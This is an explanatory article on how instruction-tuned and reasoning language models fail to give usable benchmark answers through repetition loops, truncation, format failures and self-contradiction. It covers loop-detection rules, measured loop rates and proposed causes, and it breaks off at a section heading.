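# Answer degeneration in instruction-tuned language models: repetition, format failures and self-contradiction

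## How a model's response becomes a right or wrong mark

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing, from the words so far, how likely each possible next word is and then adding one. Developers and outside evaluators test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Answer degeneration covers other ways a model can be marked wrong, besides choosing the wrong answer. The model may repeat a sentence until the evaluator's software cuts it off, reach its length limit in the middle of its reasoning, write the correct answer in a form the software cannot recognize, or reason its way to one option and then name another. "Answer degeneration" is a convenient name for these failures, not a settled technical term.

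Nearly all the models concerned are instruction-tuned. The first stage of training teaches a model only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good replies, so that it answers what a user asks and follows directions about format.

### From the question to the score

The evaluator starts by writing a prompt that contains the question, any answer options, and an answer template, which shows the model how to format its final answer. Templates differ in small ways. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, has the model end with a line such as "Answer: A" (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks with the template "Final answer: X".

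Many prompts also ask for a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. This helps because the model computes each next word from the text so far, including what it has written itself, so later steps can use intermediate results. *Solvers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a ready-made prompt of this kind that asks for the final answer on its own line at the end, to make scoring easier. Reasoning models don't need to be asked for a chain of thought, because their developers have trained them to write a long one before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit the extra writing with striking gains in competition mathematics and coding.

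The model then writes its response, which here means everything it produces for one question, including any reasoning. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the preceding tokens. A decoding rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the response is leading to an answer. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each chosen token.

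A model normally stops writing when it produces an end token, which marks the response as finished. If it doesn't, the software truncates the response, cutting it off at the token limit, which is the most tokens the evaluator allows for one question. These limits vary widely. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. Artificial Analysis allows 16,384 for most models without a trained-in chain of thought and, for reasoning models, as many as the developer permits. A response that needs 3,000 tokens would lose its ending under a limit of 2,048 but fit within 16,384. Some software adds another stopping rule. A sample task in *your first task*, a tutorial for the open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness, stops generation at the first blank line. This works for one-line answers but would cut off any model that reasons in paragraphs.

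Next the software has to find the final answer, using a rule or model called the extractor. The simplest kind is a text pattern. For arithmetic problems, lm-evaluation-harness documents one that matches the words "The answer is" followed by a number. Artificial Analysis tries its main pattern first and, if that finds nothing, tries eight looser ones in turn. It always takes the last match, because a model may correct itself.

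The last step is to compare the extracted answer with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. For a four-option question, the software checks whether two letters match. Free answers are harder to compare because equivalent answers can look different. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give "2.00" and "2$" as an example of two answers that should count as the same. For many open-ended questions, Artificial Analysis uses a second language model to judge whether the response and the reference mean the same thing. In one such test, it instructs that model to record "None" when the response contains no exact, final answer. A match is marked right, and everything else, including an empty extraction, is usually marked wrong.

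Multiple choice is no longer central to testing. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, from its main index in September 2026, though it still runs the test on new models. The index now relies on open answers and on longer tasks that models carry out with software tools. Graders still need to be able to find the answer. In one of the newer tests, a model works through an office project and must submit its files through a dedicated command. According to the test's instructions, work submitted any other way is not graded.

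An evaluator could avoid most of these steps by not letting the model write. In log-likelihood scoring, the software appends each option to the prompt in turn, computes its probability under the model, and takes the most probable option as the answer. This always produces an answer, which doesn't have to be extracted from text. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that, averaged over their models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was 39.9% with this method and 62.0% when the models could reason before answering. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do therefore have good reason to let it write, even though some responses will not yield an answer.

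### How the software picks each token

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same response every time. The alternative is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

Temperature sets how random the draw is. At temperature t, a token with raw score u has probability exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% at temperature 1. These become roughly 68%, 25%, 6% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and 38%, 29%, 21% and 12% at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why evaluators write greedy decoding as "temperature 0".

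Top-p sampling excludes improbable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. With p at 0.9, the first two tokens in the example reach only 80%, the third brings the sum to 95%, and the fourth is excluded. The set is larger when many continuations are plausible and smaller when one token dominates.

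These settings can greatly change how often a model repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue passages from web pages, and counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.36% under top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.28% for human text. GPT-2 was not instruction-tuned and had no question to answer, so the size of the gap may differ for instruction-tuned models answering test questions.

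Pipis and colleagues report that most providers of reasoning models advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops, in which the model repeats the same text or steps without progress. Artificial Analysis runs its tests at temperature 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for other models, unless the developer recommends something else.

### When an answer is usable

A final answer is usable if the model finished writing it, the grader can find it, it is the only final answer the response settles on, and it agrees with the reasoning before it. A usable answer may still be wrong.

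Suppose the question is "Pens cost €2 for a pack of three. How much do twelve pens cost?" The options are A) €6, B) €8, C) €12 and D) €24, and the reference answer is B. The evaluator asks the model to finish with "Final answer: X". The extractor searches for those two words and a colon followed by a letter from A to D. It takes the last match, or returns nothing if there is no match. Here are five invented responses.

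| Type of response | What the model writes | Extractor returns | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs at €2 cost €8. Final answer: B | B | Right |
| Looping | Twelve pens make four packs. Each pack holds three pens. Each pack holds three pens. Each pack holds three pens. (and so on to the token limit) | Nothing | Wrong |
| Truncated | Twelve pens make four packs. Each pack costs €2, so the total is 4 × | Nothing | Wrong |
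| Outside the template | Four packs at €2 cost €8, so B is the correct answer. | Nothing | Wrong |
| Self-contradictory | Four packs at €2 cost €8. Final answer: C | C | Wrong |

Accuracy over the five is 20%, although three of the responses arrive at €8 and the truncated one is a single multiplication short of it. The usable-answer rate, the share of questions for which the extractor returns an answer, is 40%. That rate counts one response too many, because the extractor does not use the reasoning and so returns the self-contradictory C as well as the sound B. Accuracy can also be too high, since a model that reasoned to €12 and then wrote "Final answer: B" would be marked right. A response that gave "Final answer: B" and later "Final answer: C" would fail the condition of a single answer, but this extractor would return C without flagging the conflict.

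The response outside the template is a format failure because it contains an answer, but not in the form the template requires. Whether it is marked wrong depends on the extractor as much as on the model. One of the fallback patterns that Artificial Analysis publishes matches a letter followed by "is the correct answer", so under those rules the same sentence is read as B and marked right. Looser patterns can extract an answer the model never gave. The last of the eight accepts a capital letter followed by a space or a punctuation mark. If the truncated response had begun "A dozen pens make four packs", that pattern would have returned option A.

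In practice, loops run far longer than the one in the table, and they need not repeat word for word. Pipis and colleagues describe two from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. On a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, the model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair. Eventually it began repeating one statement and did so for the rest of the response. On the other problem, it made a mistake applying a divisibility rule, reached a contradiction, restarted the analysis, and repeated the same mistake several times.

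### What falls outside the term

People who grade responses by hand meet many of the same cases. In one annotation scheme from 2025, human annotators marked a response to a multiple-choice question as having no valid answer for any of five reasons:

- conflicting answers, where the response commits to more than one option;
- label mismatch, where the option label does not fit the answer given with it;
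- refusal, where the model declines to answer;
- irrelevance, where the text does not address the question;
- generation limit, where the response hits the token limit before giving an answer.

None of the five categories covers writing outside the template. A person who reads "B is the correct answer" knows which option the model chose, so the format failure in the table arises only with an automatic extractor. Looping has no category of its own either. A response that loops to the token limit and one that is cut off while reasoning well can both end up under "generation limit", although more tokens might fix the second but probably wouldn't help the first.

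Degeneration is an attempt at a question that does not end in a usable answer. A refusal also leaves the evaluator without an answer, but it is not degeneration, because the text is coherent and finished and the model has not attempted the question. Models often refuse because their developers trained them to decline certain requests. A plain error is not degeneration either, because the model gave a usable answer that was wrong, and accuracy should record it as wrong. Irrelevant text may or may not be degeneration, since the model may have misread the question or lapsed into incoherence, and a reader cannot tell which from the category alone.

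The term "degeneration" comes from Holtzman and colleagues, who used it for text that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". They studied open-ended generation, in which a model continues a story or an article and many continuations are acceptable. They contrasted it with directed generation, such as translation, where the input determines most of the output and repetition is less of a problem. A test question resembles both, because the final answer may be a single letter but the chain of thought before it can run for thousands of tokens with little constraint on what the model writes.

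The term "degeneration" is looser when applied to answers than it was in 2019. It now includes format failures, which can be good prose, and truncated responses, which may have been making steady progress. Only looping has kept its original meaning. According to Pipis and colleagues, looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, then became a serious problem again with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and rechecking.

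## What counts as a loop, and how often models fall into one

Software can easily count repeated text, but repetition is a loop only if the model makes no progress. Progress is harder to measure because good answers also repeat text. A table reuses its headings, a program calls the same function many times, and a derivation carries one expression from line to line. Researchers define loops differently, and one model's loop rate is 4% under one rule and 49% under another.

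### Rules for detecting loops

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The copies may overlap and don't have to be consecutive. A response that repeats a five-token sentence without a break meets this definition after 125 tokens, and one that repeats a 30-token sentence meets it after 600. For instruction-tuned models without long reasoning, whose responses are shorter, 10 copies are enough.

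These thresholds are deliberately high. When the researchers lowered them to ten tokens repeated ten times, the share of responses flagged as loops rose from 4% to 49% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing the expression (33/(2√14))y.

An older kind of measure gives a degree of repetition instead of a yes or no. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested two such measures, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020. One is the share of n-grams, or runs of n tokens, that repeat an earlier run in the same text. Suppose a model writes "Each pack holds three pens" four times in a row, and each word is one token. The 20 words contain 17 runs of four words, but only 5 different ones, so the share of repeats is 12/17,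 or 71%. The other measure is the share of tokens that already occurred within a set distance before them. Both are useful for comparing whole texts, but a solution that reuses its notation throughout can get the same score as one that starts well and then keeps repeating a sentence.

Other rules require the copies to follow one another directly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) defines a loop as a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row, with the copies covering at least 60 tokens in total. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes numerical loops, in which a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the model repeats one or more whole sentences. In one of its examples of a numerical loop, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was computing 1 ÷ 193. The model correctly worked out that the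 decimals recur after 192 places, began to write them down, and then wrote the same 25 digits over and over.

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also use two categories, but divide loops by how exact the repetition is. A tight loop is a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the response. A soft loop is a run of at least four lines that are identical apart from list numbers, capitalization and spacing. They devised the second category for lists. When they asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, for the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", still numbered correctly.

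None of these rules takes progress into account. To do that, De Negri and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each prompt and response and judge whether the repetition still did useful work. They instructed it to treat repetition as legitimate if deleting every copy but the first would lose information the task needs. Human reviewers then checked the verdicts in the test data and confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops. Most of the 17 verdicts they overturned concerned enumerations or brute-force searches that were still covering new cases.

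This method is the closest to the definition of a loop, but the judge reads only responses that reached the token limit, so a response that loops for a while and then ends counts as healthy. Only one person reviewed each response, so the study could not measure how often two reviewers would agree. In a similar check by Lazaridis and colleagues, the first two human judgments differed on 12 of 81 responses.

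### Lists, code and circling in new words

The table applies four of the rules, as their authors wrote them, to five invented cases.

| Response | Pipis and colleagues | Chen and Wang | Lazaridis and colleagues | De Negri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-token sentence repeated to the token limit | Loop | Loop | Loop | Loop |
| A numbered list that gives the same name 40 times, then ends | No loop | No loop | Loop | No loop |
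| 25 functions in a program that share a 30-token passage but otherwise differ | Loop | No loop | No loop | No loop |
| A ten-token sentence repeated 50 times because the user asked for it | Loop | Loop | Loop | No loop |
| Reasoning that restarts in new words until the token limit | No loop | No loop | No loop | Loop |

The two exact-match rules miss the faulty list because every entry has a new number, so no long sequence recurs. The judge misses it because the response ends normally. Looping responses often do. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Gemma 4 E2B and the somewhat larger E4B 48 times each on list prompts, with reasoning mode off. Their rule found 15 loops, but only 3 of the 96 responses failed to end normally, so at least 12 of the loops ended on their own. In such cases, the user receives a complete list with dozens of wrong entries.

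Rules that compare lines can mistake legitimate structure for a loop. Read literally, the soft-loop rule would flag a program that closes four nested blocks on four successive lines, each containing only a brace. When people checked the detector on 81 responses, 5 of the 41 it had flagged were false alarms. Four of these came from lines that were empty after the software removed the list markers. The detector also missed 8 of the 44 real loops. In those 8, the repeated block was longer than 40 tokens or changed slightly from copy to copy.

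On the same 81 responses, a detector from the company Liquid AI produced one false alarm and missed 18 loops, so it seems to flag loops less readily than the detector of Lazaridis and colleagues. But on 400 responses from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, it flagged 181, while theirs flagged 74. Nobody labelled those 400 by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate. Two reasonable detectors can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the same text, and which one flags more can depend on the model.

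Correct arithmetic can also look like a loop. Duan and colleagues set their threshold at 500 tokens, reasoning that no question in their test needs more than 500 digits. But one of their published sample questions asks for √99980001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would exceed the threshold by giving it. A few such questions would not change the overall rates much, but they show why a threshold has to suit the task.

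Loops are hardest for software to detect when the model repeats its reasoning in new words. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Gemma 4 31B could spend thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode, proposing it, rejecting it and starting again. The detector of Lazaridis and colleagues flagged some of these responses because they settled into a fixed phrase, but it missed others that kept rewording remarks such as "Let me start over" until they reached the limit. The judge used by De Negri and colleagues can catch these cases because its instructions cover text that cycles without converging on an answer. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal state while writing them. In the loops they examined, the model was already cycling through the same few groups before its wording began to repeat. Their method requires access to the model's internal state,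 so most published rates come from rules applied to the text and leave out reworded loops.

### Loop rates

Rates from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the prompts, decoding settings, token limits and detection rules differ. De Negri and colleagues used the most varied set of prompts for instruction-tuned models. They drew ten responses per prompt from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On prompts that mostly involved mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, 3.2% of responses from Apertus looped to the limit, compared with 7.8% for Llama 3.1 and 8.6% for Mistral. On programming contests and medical questions, the rates for the same models, in the same order, were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.1%. Responses that reached this limit were nearly always looping. Reviewers read 1,024 of them and found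 loops in 1,001.

How often models loop depends on the form of the output as well as the subject. Chen and Wang gave models 12 prompts for prose and 24 for structured text, such as tables, logs, dialogue and JSON (a format for data records). They used the sampling settings recommended by each model's developers and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses but in 21% of its structured ones. Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of its prose responses and 16% of its structured ones. Three other models looped in 1% to 34% of their structured responses. Most of the loops in Qwen's and Llama's structured responses continued to the token limit, which happened in 59 of 360 responses for Qwen and 54 of 360 for Llama. Text inside loops made up 12% of Qwen's structured output and 16% of Llama's.

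Lazaridis and colleagues looked for prompts that make the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models loop. They sampled eight responses from each model to each of eight requests for factual lists, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 1,536 tokens. The four models looped in 1 to 8 of their 64 responses with reasoning off, and in 6 to 13 with reasoning on. The rate was much higher for some individual prompts. Gemma 4 E2B looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations, which is the source of the study's headline rate of 87.5%. When the researchers later tried two new lists, US states and chemical elements, they found no loops in 128 responses. The high rates are therefore specific to particular lists, and a model that loops on one may complete another of similar length.

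To measure looping in reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues used the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 20 responses to each problem and a limit of 30,000 tokens. They applied no repetition penalty, which would make a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Under greedy decoding, the nine models looped in 4% to 76% of responses. These rates depend mostly on the 60 problems, since repeated samples add little under greedy decoding. The instruction-tuned Phi-4 barely looped, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, looped in 43% of responses. Some other instruction-tuned models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. A smaller run on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, showed the same general pattern.

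Harder problems usually produced more loops. The researchers ranked the problems in each 15-problem test by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on the easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they got that far more often when the problem was easy. Most of the other models got stuck before reaching a solution.

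The highest rates in commercial models come from LoopBench, a test that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. It has 700 questions, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places, and four are puzzles with many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt forbids skipping steps. The open models in the table ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial models ran at their providers' default settings. Each cell shows the median across models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The 12 commercial entries are six models, each with its reasoning mode on and off.

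| Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops | All loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 19% (9–30%) | 11% (4–45%) | 36% (15–62%) |
| 5 open instruction-tuned models | 19% (18–25%) | 0.6% (0–3%) | 21% (18–25%) |
| 12 commercial entries | 13% (4–19%) | 0.4% (0–5%) | 14% (5–23%) |

Reasoning and instruction-tuned models were about equally prone to repeating digits, but reasoning models repeated sentences more often, which instruction-tuned models almost never did. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest loop rates, at 5% to 7%. Turning on reasoning mode had no consistent effect, with slightly fewer loops in those two models and slightly more in DeepSeek's model and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Part of the gap between open and commercial models may come from the settings, since the providers' defaults differed from those for the open models.

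LoopBench rates are poor estimates of how often a user will see a loop, because the designers picked tasks on which models get stuck. The same models looped far less often on ordinary exam questions. The 12 open reasoning models looped on 0% to 10% of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and on 0% to 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. No commercial model looped on more than one AIME problem or on more than 1% of the SuperGPQA questions.

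These experiments did not include the leading commercial models of late 2026, and LoopBench's commercial entries are at least a year old. Users' reports can establish that a newer model sometimes loops, but not how often, because users seldom count the responses that ended normally.

### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, even though the two studies share several models.

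The evidence that smaller models loop more often comes mainly from distilled models, which are smaller "students" trained on responses written by a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen model on the output of its reasoning model R1. On AIME problems under greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of responses from the version with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% from the 7-billion version and 37% from the 32-billion version. The pattern held when they required 60 copies instead of 20, with the smallest model looping in 72% of responses and the largest in 22%. The OpenThinker3 models show a similar pattern, with loops in 30% of responses from the smaller student, 10% from the larger one and 4% from their teacher, QwQ-32B. But the teacher was also trained differently from its students, so comparing it with them cannot isolate the effect of size.

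Duan and colleagues compared models across many families and pooled both kinds of loop. Separating their LoopBench results by family and kind of loop makes the link between model size and looping clearer. These are the rates at temperature 0.6.

| Model | Size | Numerical loops | Statement loops | All loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
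| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

Larger models in both families produce fewer statement loops, but not fewer numerical loops. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common with size, which roughly cancels the drop in statement loops. The increase also appears at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one temperature setting.

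The choice of task can therefore explain much of the disagreement. AIME answers are whole numbers of at most three digits, so a model seldom has reason to write long strings of digits. In the AIME runs by Duan and colleagues at temperature 0.6, no model had a numerical loop on more than one of the 30 problems. The loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were probably mostly verbal, and larger models are better at avoiding verbal loops. Fewer AIME problems are also hard for larger models, and hard problems make most models loop more. Size may help much less when the task is to write out 500 decimals by hand.

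Decoding settings are a less likely explanation. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, whereas Duan and colleagues always sampled and always applied a penalty to the open models. That difference should affect how high the rates are, but the distilled Qwen models' rates fall with size in both studies. At temperature 0.1, the closest setting to greedy decoding in LoopBench, the distilled models' total rates were 92%, 76% and 67% from smallest to largest, while Qwen3's were 36%, 37% and 40%.

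Larger models do not consistently loop less on lists and structured text either. On Chen and Wang's structured prompts, Qwen3-8B looped to the limit in 86 of 360 responses, compared with 59 for Qwen3-4B. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model Lazaridis and colleagues tested, had the most loops in its family with reasoning on (13 in 64 responses) and the fewest with reasoning off (1).

Differences in training can affect looping more than size does. QwQ-32B and the largest Qwen model distilled from R1 both have 32 billion parameters, but on AIME problems the first looped in 4% of responses and the second in 37%. On LoopBench, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1 looped on 15% of questions, compared with 50% for the older distilled model four times its size. The finding that larger models loop less is well supported for verbal loops within the two Qwen families,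 on mathematics problems and puzzles. It does not extend to strings of digits, and it does not reliably predict which of two differently trained models will loop more.

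## Why loops start and why they do not end

Models often repeat themselves briefly and then continue normally. A loop forms only when a model starts repeating and then fails to stop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate risks, called loop entry and loop persistence. The probability that a model enters a loop and is still in it n steps later is at most p × qⁿ, where p is the probability of entering the loop and q is the probability of staying in it at each step. Small changes in q therefore have a large effect. If q is 0.99, a model in a loop has a 37% chance of still being there after 100 steps, compared with 0.6% if q is 0.95.

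Whether a model enters a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages. Repeated phrases made up most of the text in 26.6% of continuations under greedy decoding and 5.9% under top-p sampling at 0.9. The researchers then went back to where each loop began, replaced two tokens with alternatives from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The rates fell to 10.8% and 0.7%. The greedy result is stronger evidence because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the replacements, whereas sampling again from the same point might have avoided it anyway.

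### When going back is easier than going forward

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping in reasoning models to imperfect learning. Their main clue is that distilled students loop far more than their teachers. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows how a learning error can produce a loop. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text goes back with probability p, for instance by restating a fact, and takes the correct step forward with probability 1 − p. Going back is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. The correct step forward is hard to learn because there are n equally common kinds of problem, each requires a different step, and the student cannot tell them apart.

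Training pushes a model to give high probability to the text it sees. If the student gives probability q₀ to going back and q₁ to qₙ to the n forward steps, its average training loss is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each forward step has probability (1 − p)/n. The student learns correctly how often to go back, but it divides the remaining probability equally among the forward steps because it cannot distinguish them.

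With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student assigns a probability of 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each forward step. The forward steps total 0.7, but going back is the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding goes back, returns to the same choice, and goes back again. The teacher assigns 0.7 to the one correct step, so greedy decoding from the teacher always moves on. For the student, going back becomes the most probable choice once n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 2.3 here, so three indistinguishable steps are enough. The result also applies to steps that are many tokens long, because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

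Real students can usually tell some of the options apart, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a task with known correct probabilities. They built small mazes, called star graphs, in which a start point leads to a junction with five separate paths out. Each training example lists the connections in one maze, names the start and the goal, and gives a walk between them. At every point, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the junction is difficult, because everywhere else there is only one way forward.

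The researchers trained a model with about 85 million parameters on two million of these walks. When each path was four steps long, the model did not learn which one led to the goal. Under greedy decoding it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of new mazes, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned the correct turn, reached the goal almost every time and did not loop. Since the chance of going back was 0.3 in both versions, the difference came from how hard the turn was to learn.

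Random sampling ended most of these loops but did not correct the learning error behind them. In a version where the training walks sometimes took a wrong path, the model reached the goal in 72.25% of mazes at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in a real response. They cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the letter-pairing problem just before the final loop, then had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. This fits the proposition, since the student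 gave much less probability to moving forward, but it does not show that the student had divided that probability among steps it could not tell apart.

### Taking the same wrong turn again

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training walk followed a random one of the five paths to its end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20% at the junction. The trained model came close, with errors of around five percentage points.

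Those small errors were enough to cause loops under greedy decoding, because the same path ranked first on consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. The model reached the goal in 44% of mazes, compared with about 99% when it sampled. The second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time. Copying the previous choice would not explain this, since greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path. The researchers conclude that the errors persist from one visit to the next. When they changed the training walks to make visited paths slightly less likely, the model never took the same path twice and always reached the goal.

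Hard choices and persistent errors can combine to make a model prefer a path it has just found to be wrong. Pipis and colleagues built a maze with ten paths, in which the training walks took the correct path half the time and four of the nine wrong ones 12.5% of the time each. Suppose the student cannot identify the correct path but can recognize the wrong one it has just tried. It should give that path a probability of 12.5%, because the training walks returned to it that often. The remaining 87.5% is spread over nine paths that look alike, or 9.7% each, so greedy decoding chooses the failed path again. The trained model looped heavily in this maze and reached the goal only 15% of the time, and the researchers offer this calculation as a possible explanation.

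Similarly, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restarting and making the same mistake on the divisibility problem. Pipis and colleagues cut its response off at the first contradiction and sampled 50 continuations at temperature 0.7 from both this student model and its teacher. The teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 of its continuations, and the student did so in 19.

The maze experiments show that these errors can cause loops, but not how many of the loops in real models they cause. Each step in a maze is a single token, and the researchers know what probability it should have. A step in a mathematical argument can take many forms, so it is hard to measure how much probability a model gives it. The evidence from real responses covers two problems and one student, and other causes may have contributed in both. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They had to retrain the maze models after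 finding an error in how their software handled padding, the filler tokens that bring training examples to equal length. The main conclusions held, although some effects changed in strength.

The maze experiments imitate distillation, but Pipis and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to cause similar errors. They describe it as roughly equivalent to sampling several attempts from a model and training it on the correct ones. Those attempts are better than the model's usual work, so the model still can't learn everything in them. The researchers could compare only one pair of models. A version of Phi-4-reasoning with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45% of its greedy responses on AIME problems, about as often as the original.

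### What the training text and the task contribute

A student can overuse circular steps only if it has learned to write them. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how repetition in training text affects repetition in output. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers, and sorted the text in each by the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. They then divided each collection into six parts with the same number of words and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

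Texts sorted by repetition may also differ in subject or style, so this comparison cannot show that repetition was the cause. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with complete collections. During training, they hid some of the repeated phrases, so the models had to predict the next word without them. The output became much less repetitive, even though the models had trained on the same text. This is good evidence that models learn to repeat themselves from ordinary repetition, which is common in well-written text.

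The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on two different sets of instruction data. One was Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and replies, and they built the other from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of repeated two-word sequences.

| Fine-tuning data | Repetition in the data | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
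| Alpaca and the Wikipedia set | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| The Wikipedia set | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Instruction tuning sharply reduced repetition when the tuning data contained little of it, and slightly increased it when the data contained the most. These two datasets also differ in content and purpose, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern could help explain why reasoning models, whose training text contains a lot of backtracking, loop more than other instruction-tuned models.

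Duan and colleagues found that statement loops often began after the model failed to solve a problem but kept trying. They counted words that begin a new line of thought, such as "But" and "Wait", in 50 looping responses and 50 others. These words were most frequent just before the repetition began, and they also received an unusually large share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. The researchers conclude that this shift in attention drives the loop. But a model that is stuck for any reason would probably write "Wait" more often, so the comparison cannot show whether the shift causes the loop or is a symptom of being stuck.

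Numerical loops can start in the middle of a correct calculation, as in the earlier example of 1 ÷ 193. Some answers contain long runs of repeating digits, and writing them fills the recent text with repetition. Duan and colleagues infer this explanation from the kinds of task that produce numerical loops, and did not test it by changing the digits.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

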